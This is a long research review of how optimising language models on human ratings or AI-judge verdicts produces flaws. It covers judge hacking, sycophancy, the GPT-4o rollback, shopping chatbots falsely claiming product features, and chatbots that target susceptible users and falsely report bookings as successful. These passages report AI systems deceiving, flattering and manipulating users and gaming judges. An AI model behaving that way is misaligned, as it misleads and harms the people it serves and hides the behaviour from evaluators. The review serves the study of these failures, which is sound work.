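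Evaluators who did not know which policy they were judging accepted more of the trained policies' wrong outputs, and that measurement still stands. The reading results are poor evidence that well-run RLHF has this effect. The programming results are better evidence, although their reward came from a rule that imitates evaluators rather than from evaluators' labels. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but they dispute how much this experiment reveals about that incentive's effect in ordinary training.

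### Telling a learned flaw from a faulty set-up

Training on true correctness removed both the human judgements and the missing-passage problem from the reward, so their effects cannot be separated. A better experiment would use two reward models that differ only in whether the evaluators who labelled the same preference pairs were hurried or had ample time. The reward models and policies would all have the information needed to tell right from wrong. Another policy, trained on true correctness, would show whether the training method can improve accuracy at all.

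New evaluators would then judge the policies' outputs without knowing which policy produced them, and the experimenters would compare their verdicts with the truth. If convincing errors became more common only in the policy trained on hurried labels, that policy learned them from the evaluators' haste. If they became more common in both policies, the cause could be the set-up or a flaw that even unhurried evaluators miss.

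Without an experiment that changes the reward, even a large effect can be hard to interpret. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) compared open models before and after post-training, the stages that turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. Post-training raised the rate of invented citations from 4.8% to 56.7%. A simple preference model that saw only surface features of citations preferred the post-trained output 86% of the time, mainly because it contained more citations. These results are consistent with evaluators rewarding sources without checking them, but Naboulsi's answer to the title question is "possibly, but not proven". A model that has simply learned to follow instructions might also produce citations when asked, and the invented citations did not concentrate where Naboulsi had predicted.

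Newer experiments do change the reward, but they replace people with AI judges, which are language models that decide whether an answer is right. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), a small model answered school mathematics problems with little room to reason and learned from its own verdicts on its answers. The judge's approval rate rose from 72% to 94%, while true accuracy stayed at about 20%. When the model was rewarded for correct answers instead, accuracy rose by three points and the judge's approval did not become inflated.

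Zhou also shows that the gap between approval and accuracy cannot exceed the share of wrong answers. The gap can be as large as 80 points for a policy with 20% accuracy, but only 28 points for one with 72% accuracy. This may partly explain why shortened passages are so risky, since they keep accuracy low and leave many wrong answers that the policy can make convincing.

The judge could have caught most of these errors. It accepted 72% of wrong answers when told to recompute the solution, but only about 1% when it had to commit to its own answer before using the one it was checking. Hurried evaluators who read a fluent solution first may also accept wrong answers, but the experiment did not test people.

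A control run with a correct reward is easy to leave out, but it changed the conclusion in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026). Two small models trained on AI judges' verdicts made no detectable gains in accuracy, while the judges accepted more and more of their answers. One judge's acceptance rate for the smaller model rose from 57% to 91% as the model's accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. Rewarding correct answers instead raised the larger model's accuracy by 5.4 points, so the judges' verdicts caused its lack of progress. The smaller model made no detectable gain even with the correct reward, so the judges alone cannot explain its failure to improve.

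In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) come closest to the experiment described above, because they changed a few verdicts and kept the rest of the training the same. They taught small models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". Twelve of the 750 training questions were about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, and the model already answered these correctly. When the grader accepted all twelve answers, the trained model said "I don't know" to 5% of held-out questions about former-state capitals it had known. When the grader rejected all twelve, it did so for 90%.

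When a judge made an isolated error and rewarded a wrong answer, the model memorised that answer for that question, but only about 9% of the effect carried over to new questions. Errors about a recognisable kind of question or answer can spread much further. A majority vote of five AI judges did not prevent the refusals, because the judges erred in the same way. Overall accuracy and refusal rates did not reveal the problem either, so a developer who watched only those figures would not have known which twelve labels to recheck.

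## Agreement with the user, from rater preferences to GPT-4o

Giving evaluators more time and a better view helps little when they can already see a feature and like it. The best-studied example is sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with or flatter users who are wrong.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five AI assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants gave warmer feedback on an argument when users said they liked it. When users replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. These models are long out of date, but the researchers also looked for the cause in the preference data, and later work builds on that analysis.

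### What evaluators preferred

Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 preference pairs from Anthropic's published HH-RLHF dataset and had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, assertiveness and agreement with the user's views. They then fitted a model to predict the evaluators' choices from these features alone. It predicted the choice correctly for 71.3% of new pairs, nearly matching a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

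Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features, though not always the top one. No single feature changed the probability of an answer being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. A 56% preference corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.24, which is enough to matter under strong optimisation. Evaluators also rewarded truthfulness, so when the user is wrong, an answer that agrees with them gains from agreement but loses for being untrue. The analysis doesn't show which effect is larger.

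The researchers therefore compared agreeable answers with corrections directly, using 266 common misconceptions. For each one, they had an answer that convincingly agreed with the user, a bare correction, and a correction with an explanation. The reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeable answer above the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction above the agreeable answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeable answer higher 45% of the time.

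The 95% figure exaggerates the problem. The researchers used a similar reward model to pick each agreeable answer as the best of 4,096 attempts, then compared these answers with human-written corrections that gave no supporting detail. The comparison with explained corrections is fairer.

Human evaluators also tended to prefer the correction that came with an explanation, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They couldn't look anything up, and they were not the users who held the misconceptions. Their mistakes therefore show how hard it is to judge a persuasive falsehood, rather than how much people enjoy hearing that they are right.

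Optimising for the Claude 2 reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Using it to pick the best of up to 32 answers reduced two of the three kinds of sycophancy that Sharma and colleagues measured. During reinforcement learning, however, biased feedback and the repetition of users' mistakes both increased. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training must also have contributed.

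### How much of the agreement was deserved

Agreeing with the user is a flaw only if the user is wrong. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore assessed the user's claim as well as the response. Their grader was a language model, which matched people's judgements on about 92% of the examples they checked. The table shows their results for three datasets. The last two columns give the more agreeable answer's lead, which is how often it was preferred minus how often the less agreeable answer was preferred.

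| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Lead, all claims (points) | Lead, invalid moral or interpersonal claims (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

Excluding ties, evaluators chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. The first two figures are close to the 60% preference that grew to 94% of outputs in the earlier hypothetical example. But much of the agreement in these datasets was deserved. In HH-RLHF, the more agreeable answer led by 14.5 points when the user made a valid factual claim, far more than when the user made an invalid moral one.

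This weakens the simple explanation that evaluators like flattery and models learn to flatter them. The 23-point lead in Chatbot Arena is still large and occurs where agreement is most likely to do harm. Chatbot Arena collects votes from people comparing answers to their own questions, while Community Alignment recruits evaluators in five countries to study differences in values. The preference for agreement evidently depends on who the evaluators are and what they are asked to do.

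Bhattacharjee and colleagues also point out that if most users in a dataset are right, evaluators will have good reason to prefer answers that agree with them. The reward model may then learn to reward agreement in general, including when the user is wrong.

### When training increases agreement

Shapira and colleagues worked out exactly when optimising for a given reward makes sycophancy more common. Take a request in which the user expresses a false belief. Let A be 1 for an answer that endorses the belief and 0 for one that corrects it, and let p be the share of the starting model's answers that endorse it. If training reaches the ideal solution at pressure β, then

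new share − p = Cov(A, e^(β·r)) / Z

Cov is the covariance across the starting model's answers. It is positive when agreeing answers have a higher average value of e^(β·r) than correcting ones. The formula follows from the exact solution given earlier, in which the new share is the average of A·e^(β·r), divided by Z. Z is the average of e^(β·r), so subtracting the old share leaves the covariance divided by Z.

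Because every answer either agrees or corrects, the formula can be written as

new share − p = p·(1 − p)·(M₁ − M₀) / Z

where M₁ is the average of e^(β·r) among agreeing answers and M₀ is the average among correcting answers. Agreement becomes more common exactly when M₁ is larger than M₀.

Under weak pressure, only the ordinary average scores matter:

new share − p ≈ β·p·(1 − p)·Δ

Here the flaw is agreement with the user, and Δ is the reward gap for this request. If p = 20%, Δ = 0.41 and the pressure is 0.1, agreement rises by about 0.7 percentage points.

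Because of the factor p·(1 − p), a model that is confident of the facts barely changes how often it agrees. The factor is 0.25 for a model that agrees half the time but only about 0.001 for one that agrees once in a thousand answers. But strong pressure can weaken this protection. If every agreeing answer scores 0.41 higher than every correcting one, the model that started at one in a thousand agrees in just under 1% of its answers at a pressure of 5, and in about 5% at a pressure of 10.

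Strong pressure can also reverse the change, because the exponential gives so much weight to the highest scores. Suppose all agreeing answers score 1, while 95% of correcting answers score 0 and the other 5% score 3. Agreeing answers then score 0.85 higher on average. If the starting model agrees half the time, the share of agreeing answers rises to 58% at a pressure of 1 but falls to 26% at a pressure of 2, where the few corrections that score 3 get most of the weight.

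The reverse can also happen. If 5% of the agreeing answers are exceptionally persuasive and the rest score poorly, mild training makes agreement less common and stronger training makes it more common. A developer who tested only a lightly trained version would wrongly conclude that the training reduces agreement.

For best-of-N selection, Shapira and colleagues prove a similar result:

new share − p = N · Cov(A, U^(N−1))

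U is an answer's rank, measured as the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher. Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so even a tiny gap can have a large effect if it is consistent. If 20% of answers agree with the user and each scores just above every answer that corrects the user, the selected answer agrees 59% of the time with N = 4 and 97% with N = 16. In practice the two groups' scores overlap, which makes the effect smaller.

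### From evaluators' labels to the reward gap

The gap comes from the labels, and in particular from mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects the user. A comparison of two agreeing answers can show which is better written, but not whether agreement is better than correction. Shapira and colleagues summarise the mixed pairs in a single number:

B = average of ln(P / (1 − P))

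P is the probability that evaluators prefer the agreeing answer in a given mixed pair, and the average is over all such pairs the starting model could produce. If there are enough evaluator choices and they fit the Bradley–Terry model, B equals the reward gap.

Real choices don't fit the model perfectly, so the researchers also prove a lower bound:

Δ ≥ B − ε / (δ·(1 − δ))

Here ε is the fitted model's average error in predicting choices between mixed pairs, and all the true and predicted probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. If these probabilities lie between 10% and 90% and the average error is 2 percentage points, the gap is at least B minus 0.22. A bias in the labels smaller than 0.22 might not produce a gap in favour of agreement.

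A majority preference for agreement is not enough either, because B averages log-odds, not wins. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers are mildly flattering and beat a correction 60% of the time, while the other 10% are fawning and win only 1% of the time. Evaluators then prefer agreement in 54% of mixed pairs, but their strong preference against the fawning answers outweighs their mild preference for the others. B is about −0.09, so the average score favours correction.

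By the exact formula, however, agreement in this example starts to increase once the pressure exceeds about 0.1. At a pressure of 5, the odds of an agreeing answer are nearly seven times what they were at the start. Training can drop the fawning answers that evaluators hate and keep the mild flattery they slightly prefer, so evaluators who punish only blatant flattery may end up with a model that flatters them more subtly.

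Balancing the topics in a dataset does not remove the bias. Evaluators can prefer responses that agree with the user, whichever side of a political dispute the user is on, and the reward model then learns to score agreement highly.

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why evaluators might do this. Evaluators may find agreement kinder or more supportive even if they don't share the user's belief, or they may share the belief and think the agreeing answer is right. The researchers conjecture that if the second reason is important, sycophancy should be worse when the same people write the requests and judge the answers. The large lead for agreement with invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena fits this conjecture, but the datasets differ in too many other ways to test it.

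### Tests with open reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested their account on factual questions to which they had added pressure from the user, who either suggested an answer or challenged the model's first answer. For each prompt, they instructed a model to write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, and scored all 128 with publicly available reward models.

The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The proportion was similar for three reward models with 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters. Commercial developers often use much larger reward models, so the figure may not apply to their products.

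The researchers then divided the prompts by the sign of the gap and applied best-of-N to a separate model's answers. As N increased, agreement became more common on prompts where the gap favoured it and less common on the others, as the theory predicts. A version of this model trained with reinforcement learning was more sycophantic, but that comparison involves only one pair of models and doesn't show that the measured gaps were the cause.

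The 30–40% figure needs some caution. The agreeing and correcting answers came from different instructions, so they may also differ in warmth, confidence or length, and Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or the strength of sentiment. Some prompts also contain no clear mistake. In one template the user suggests the correct answer, and one example question asks for the model's favourite colour. The best-of-N result is more convincing, because the gap measured on one set of answers predicted how selection would change another set.

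### Subtracting points for agreement

If a reward model favours agreement with false beliefs, developers could subtract points for it. Shapira and colleagues propose the corrected reward

r(x, y) − λ·A(x, y)

for requests that contain a false belief, and leave the reward unchanged for all others. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement on a given request is

λ = max(0, (1/β)·ln(M₁ / M₀))

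If every agreeing answer scores 0.41 higher than every correcting one, λ is 0.41, which cancels the gap exactly. λ is zero if training would not have increased agreement anyway.

This correction gives the policy closest to what ordinary RLHF would have produced, among those that agree with the false belief no more often than the starting model does. It is meant to keep the other benefits of training. It does not remove existing sycophancy, so a model that agreed with 20% of false claims before training will still agree with 20% of them afterwards. Developers who want a lower rate need a larger penalty.

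The researchers also derive a version with one value of λ for all requests, because calculating a separate penalty for each one would take a lot of computation and might not carry over to new requests. This version limits average agreement, so sycophancy could still increase on some requests if it falls on others. They note that Papadatos and Freedman reduced sycophancy in 2024 by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward during best-of-N selection. Nobody has yet tested whether the minimal penalty preserves more of the benefits of RLHF than a cruder one.

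Detecting agreement is the hard part. The detector could be another language model, a small classifier, or a probe of the model's internal activity. Users often imply their beliefs instead of stating them, and a neutral answer can be hard to tell from a mildly approving one. If the detector consistently misses some kind of agreement, training will favour that kind, and the detector's blind spot will replace the evaluators'.

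The penalty also requires someone to know that the user is wrong. This is feasible for trivia questions with an answer key, but much harder when a user describes an argument with a friend. If developers penalised all agreement instead, they would teach the model to contradict users who are right.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Over 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

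By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, which cover qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give in ChatGPT. Users rate single answers rather than comparing pairs, but their ratings also measure what people approve of. The update also included changes involving memory and more recent data.

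Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares the results, users seemed to like it. But some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were worried about its tone and style. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but its release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and it had not told its testers to look for it. OpenAI trusted the users' response over the testers' unease, and later called this "the wrong call".

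The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this problem. OpenAI describes such tests as measuring thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences in side-by-side comparisons, and usage. If users like undeserved agreement, a model that learned to provide it from their ratings will also do well on a test that uses the same kind of rating. The expert testers, who were judging the model against the company's written principles, did notice something wrong.

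OpenAI is less certain about the cause. A few days earlier, in a short post called *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In the longer post, it offers only an "early assessment" that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, may have combined to cause the problem. The company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user feedback probably made the shift larger.

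This explanation is consistent with the theory above. When developers add reward signals together, the difference in total reward between two responses is the weighted sum of the differences in each signal. Suppose the main signal scores correcting the user 0.3 higher than agreeing, while user ratings score agreeing 0.8 higher. If user ratings have a quarter of the total weight, correcting scores 0.025 higher overall, but if they have a third, agreeing scores 0.07 higher. A modest change in the weights can therefore reverse the direction of training, even if the ratings are useful in other respects.

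But these numbers are invented, and OpenAI did not publish the real ones. It also did not report, in either post, any results from training the same update without the thumbs ratings, which would be the obvious way to test the explanation. OpenAI has established that it added the signal, that the updated model was more sycophantic, and that its checks failed to stop the release. It is plausible, but not established, that the new signal caused the change.

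Memory may also have contributed. OpenAI said it had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Later evidence makes it more likely that memory played a part. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a matching profile of the user directly before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points on average across 14 models. This happened without any further training, so a better reward model would not necessarily prevent it.

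They also found that an AI judge can be the source of the bias. They had one grade answers for qualities such as empathy and supportiveness, and trained a small model on its grades. The model's rate of inappropriate agreement was about 3 points higher than when the judge's instructions played those qualities down. The researchers had picked qualities likely to have this effect, and qualities chosen at random raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others.

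After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and block releases over problems with a model's behaviour, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That might help if people come to regret bad advice, but not if they never learn it was bad.

### Whether agreeable advice leads people astray

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that people approve of harmful agreement. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed either to be about as sycophantic as commercial models or not to be sycophantic.

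People who talked to the sycophantic version became more convinced that they had been in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated its answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. An evaluator's label would reflect the higher rating but not the reduced willingness to repair the relationship.

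The sycophantic version of the chatbot was less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider that person's point of view. This could keep users from noticing the problem, because a user who hears nothing about the other side has little reason to think anything is missing.

In the version that *Science* published under the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) report three experiments with a total of 2,405 people. They also found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than other people did. The experiments measured people's stated intentions, not their behavior. Because the experiments compared one chatbot with another, they cannot show whether people would have been better off without AI advice.

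*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) did include a comparison without AI. It gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how much money to share with a stranger, how much to save, or how to estimate a tax bill. For each decision, participants first said which way they were leaning, then had either no chat, a few minutes with an ordinary chatbot, or a few minutes with one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning.

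The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, in that 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. Yet compared with no chat, it brought people who started on opposite sides closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. Of the 249 experts the researchers surveyed, 82.3% predicted that it would move them further apart, as it should if sycophancy pushes people further in the direction they already favour. The chatbot also made people more accurate on questions with a correct answer.

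With the more sycophantic chatbot, 77% of the considerations supported the user, and most of the convergence disappeared. But the two sides did not move apart relative to no chat. The estimated change was −0.033 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about 0.07, so the experiment rules out anything more than a very small average divergence.

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect chatbots to be agreeable and discount their statements accordingly, while still picking up useful information. People who used AI less often outside the experiment converged less after talking to the ordinary chatbot, which supports this explanation. The researchers do not claim that sycophancy is harmless in every setting. Few people have much of their identity invested in a tax calculation, so the effect may well differ in politics or in personal conflicts like those Cheng and colleagues studied.

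The two studies' findings also seem to conflict on what users like. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. But their ordinary chatbot was already about as sycophantic as commercial models, whereas Cheng and colleagues compared that level with a much lower one. People may like the amount of agreement they currently get without wanting more. Conlon and Schwardmann also found no upward trend in sycophancy since 2024 across 102 other models, which fits this idea. The favourable A/B test of the GPT-4o update fits it less well, although that update changed other things too.

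How harmful sycophancy looks also depends on the comparison. Conlon and Schwardmann's more sycophantic chatbot did not detectably worsen the average decision compared with no advice. But it stated fewer facts and gave the right answer less often than the ordinary chatbot, so its users got less help than they could have. They rated it only 0.07 points lower for usefulness on a five-point scale.

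## Shopping and advice chatbots rated before the outcome is known

People usually rate a chatbot's advice when the conversation ends, before they have bought the product or lived with the decision, so they can only rate how well they expect things to turn out. The thumbs ratings behind the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew have the same limitation. A chatbot can get a better rating by giving better advice or by making the user more optimistic, and nobody can tell from the rating which it did.

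More time or a fuller view of the conversation would not remove this blind spot, because what the evaluator needs to know has not happened yet. In *RLHS*, short for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, Kaiqu Liang and colleagues at Princeton University compare ratings based on foresight with ratings based on hindsight. In simplified form, the two are

foresight rating = Σₛ b(s | chat)·U(a, s)

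hindsight rating = Σₛ w(s)·U(a, s)

Here U(a, s) is the benefit of an action a, such as buying a particular television, if the facts about it are s. The evaluator's beliefs after the chat are b, and w is a prediction of the facts that doesn't depend on what the chatbot said. Both ratings depend on what the chatbot persuaded the customer to do, but only the foresight rating depends on what it persuaded the customer to believe.

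Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and the shop has none. An honest chatbot says so, and the customer leaves with a benefit of 0. A dishonest one falsely claims that a television has 8K, so the customer buys it expecting a benefit of 1 but gets −1. If evaluators choose as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, they prefer the dishonest chatbot 73% of the time when they rate at the end of the chat, but 27% of the time when they rate after the television arrives.

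### Customers who were satisfied but worse off

The Princeton researchers built a simulated shop to test this. Each customer chose between three products, had one essential requirement and wanted the lowest price. The chatbot had a table of the products' features, some marked as unspecified. Customers could see at most the prices and had to ask the chatbot about everything else.

The researchers scored the true benefit as 0 if the customer bought nothing and −1 if the product lacked the required feature. If the product had the feature, the score was the lowest price of any product with that feature divided by the price paid.

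A large language model simulated the customers. It read conversations with two shops' chatbots and chose the one with the more satisfactory service, and the researchers used 10,000 of these choices to train small chatbots. As training went on, satisfaction rose while true benefit fell. One chatbot, based on Meta's Llama-2-7B, reached an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, with an average benefit of −0.71. Only an unsuitable purchase scores below 0, and none scores below −1, so at least 71% of the customers must have bought something that lacked the feature they needed.

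In one conversation, a customer asked for the cheapest television with 8K resolution. Two televisions had it, at $1,438 and $1,860. A third cost $1,010, but its resolution was unspecified. The chatbot trained on ordinary feedback said that the $1,010 television had 8K, and the customer bought it. A chatbot trained with hindsight recommended the one at $1,438.

To provide hindsight, the researchers had a language model simulate what happened after the customer's decision, such as the customer discovering that the new television lacked 8K. The simulated customer then chose between the two shops with this knowledge. Training on these choices raised the average benefit to 0.18 but lowered average satisfaction to 0.41.

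Chatbots that recommended restaurants and online courses showed a similar pattern. So did chatbots trained with direct preference optimization, although ordinary feedback did somewhat less damage with that method (the average benefit was −0.51).

### The study with 200 people

The researchers then recruited 200 people to use two chatbots, one trained on ordinary feedback and one trained with hindsight. Each person received a shopping task, asked about the required feature or the price, decided whether to buy, and immediately rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

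| Chatbot trained on | Rating after the chat (1–5) | Rating after the outcome (1–5) | True benefit | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Feedback with simulated hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The chatbots' first ratings barely differed, so a developer relying on them would have had no reason to prefer the chatbot that served people better. For the chatbot trained on ordinary feedback, the researchers found no significant correlation between people's first ratings and the true benefit.

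These people also gave lower ratings than the simulated customers, who gave the chatbot trained on ordinary feedback almost perfect ratings. The two tests used different underlying models, so their ratings are not directly comparable. Still, the simulation may exaggerate how much ordinary evaluators would reward false optimism, and therefore how quickly training would produce it.

The researchers checked their simulated evaluator against people. In ten scenarios, each judged by 30 people, the simulated evaluator always preferred the same shop as the majority. Ten scenarios are too few to establish close agreement, because an evaluator that agreed with the majority only 74% of the time would still match it in all ten about 5% of the time.

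### Confident claims about unknown features

In *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), several of the same researchers looked more closely at what the shopping chatbots had learned to say. They use the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech produced with indifference to the truth. In a third of cases, the chatbot knew that the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted. In another third it knew that the product lacked the feature, and in the rest it had no information either way. The table shows how often a Llama-3-8B chatbot told the customer that the product had the feature.

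| What the chatbot's information showed | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Feature unspecified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Before RLHF, when the chatbot claimed that a product had a feature, it had been told that the product had it in 73% of cases. After RLHF, this fell to 39%, not much better than the 33% it would have scored by making the claim every time. When the chatbot had not been told whether the product had the feature, it acknowledged this in 62.3% of cases before RLHF but only 9.7% after.

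Liang and colleagues also asked the chatbot multiple-choice questions about the products' features and used the probabilities it assigned to the answers as a measure of its beliefs. These beliefs stayed largely intact, but its claims to customers followed them much less closely than before. An index of this gap, equal to 1 minus the absolute correlation between beliefs and claims, rose by about 0.29. Teaching such a chatbot more facts would probably not help much, since it already had the relevant information and did not pass it on.

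RLHF also made paltering more common and more harmful. Paltering means using true statements to mislead, for example by praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. Before RLHF, conversations with paltering had an average benefit 0.49 lower than similar conversations without it. After RLHF, the difference was 0.89. The figure for unsupported claims barely changed. A fact-checker who examined each sentence separately might approve these misleading answers, but a bad purchase would still lower their hindsight ratings.

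Liang and colleagues tested chatbots trained in the earlier project, so their findings do not independently confirm the shopping results. The effect was also much smaller on a broader set of 2,400 scenarios, where the four kinds of misleading language they measured became about 8–10% more frequent.

### Users who are easier to influence

A shopkeeper can at least check the facts about a television later. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) studied chatbots in more personal settings. Simulated users discussed personal problems, asked for help with bookings, asked whether to do something risky, or raised political questions. The researchers repeatedly trained the chatbot on its best- and worst-rated conversations, without a separate reward model.

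Users' ratings had several kinds of blind spot. Some users liked hearing approval of a harmful wish. In the booking setting, users could not see that the booking tool had failed, so they gave good ratings when the chatbot told them the booking had succeeded. Timing mattered most when users asked about a risk. Those who took it had a good experience at first, and the ratings ended before any later harm could change how they rated the chatbot. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users more likely to take the risk.

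The original chatbot had been through safety training and almost always behaved well, except in some of the conversations about risks. Harmful responses still became common within a few rounds of training.

At first, all the simulated users rewarded harmful responses, which is unrealistic for conversations about personal problems. Williams and colleagues therefore reduced the share of such users to as little as 2% and gave the chatbot notes about each user's character. The chatbot learned to behave harmfully with the susceptible users and normally with the rest.

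The exact solution for RLHF given earlier suggests why the other 98% offered so little protection. In that formula, an output's probability depends on the scores of possible outputs for the same request. If the request includes notes that distinguish susceptible users from others, good feedback from the others does not cancel the reward gap for a susceptible user. In further experiments with equal numbers of susceptible and other users, the chatbot could also tell the two groups apart from subtle differences in a user's first message, or from a second message, though this was sometimes harder.

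This makes the behaviour hard to find by sampling. If a chatbot behaves harmfully with only 2% of users, a tester who checks conversations with 100 randomly chosen users has a 13% chance of seeing no harmful ones. A standard test that includes no information about users may never trigger the behaviour. Williams and colleagues found that their training often had little effect on scores in existing tests of sycophancy and toxicity. When 2% of users were susceptible, the scores were no worse than before training.

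The researchers also tried using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This helped in some settings, but no version worked reliably. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from learning to falsely claim success, but the chatbot learned to discourage users from booking instead. For example, when the booking tool failed, it would dwell on the inconvenience of the event. The filter often missed this subtler behaviour.

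For personal problems and political questions, the filter recognised most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot still became harmful after training only on the borderline ones that remained. Plausibly, the slightly worse of these conversations still received higher ratings, and the chatbot extrapolated from them.

Adding ordinary safety examples did not reliably help either, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. They did improve the chatbot's scores on the standard tests, which could give a developer false confidence.

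### Evidence from real users

Language models played the users in all these training experiments, which is an obvious objection to them. Williams and colleagues wrote instructions that led some simulated users to reward harmful behaviour, so their results show how training responds to such feedback but not how common it is. They did not test real users, partly for ethical reasons, and argue that a small susceptible minority is enough for the results to matter.

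That argument is reasonable, but real feedback is much sparser than simulated feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that only about 0.1% of messages from Meta's chatbot received a heart from the user. If 2% of messages went to susceptible users who reacted at the same rate, a million messages would yield about 20 hearts from those users. A company that handles billions of messages could still collect tens of thousands, though they would be mixed with many reactions unrelated to the harmful behaviour.

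Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict these hearts and used it alongside reward models for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, the chatbot trained with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them, but its score from the helpfulness reward model fell by 16%. It also said "bye" in 2.8% of its responses, up from 0.7%, and sometimes ended conversations for no reason. Users often leave a heart as they finish a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one.

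The reward model predicted users' reactions well, with a correlation of 0.95 between its scores and real reactions across ten versions of the chatbot. The researchers had chosen heart reactions partly because people who gave more of them were more likely to still be using the chatbot in the second week. But continued use does not show that the chatbot's advice was good, and the live test did not track what happened to people who followed the advice.

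*Who's in Charge?* (2026) provides evidence that users sometimes approve of conversations that might do harm later. It examined real conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the chatbot might undermine people's ability to form their own beliefs or make their own decisions. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for this received more thumbs-up ratings than average. A preference model trained to value helpful, honest and harmless answers did not reliably discourage such responses either. However, some users may want to hand over a decision, and conversations with potential for harm may not have caused any.

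A few researchers have asked users for a second rating later. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to ask eight people to rate their chatbot conversations, then rate them again after a related email arrived. They collected both ratings for 71 conversations, on average 44 hours apart. Trust changed in 40 of these conversations and fell in 32.

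One participant relied on the chatbot when confidently telling colleagues about a workplace policy, then learned that the policy had been repealed. An immediate rating cannot reflect this sort of error. But the fall in trust was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045), and the researchers tested five qualities, so chance could explain it. Also, most of the conversations were about homework.

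Larger studies have measured how people fare after using a chatbot. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports a month-long experiment that compared chatbots that sought a relationship with the user to chatbots that avoided one. The relationship-seeking chatbots improved people's mood slightly more during conversations, but this advantage faded with repeated use and did not lead to better psychological or social health. Rewarding the improvement in mood would have trained the chatbots to produce an effect with no measurable lasting benefit.

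### The limits of hindsight

With simulated hindsight, developers do not have to wait for real outcomes or expose people to bad ones. The Princeton researchers argue that the simulator doesn't have to be very accurate, because its errors do not depend on what the chatbot says, so the chatbot gains nothing by distorting the facts. When they replaced the large simulator with the small chatbot's own underlying model, the average benefit fell only from 0.18 to 0.12, compared with −0.71 from ordinary feedback.

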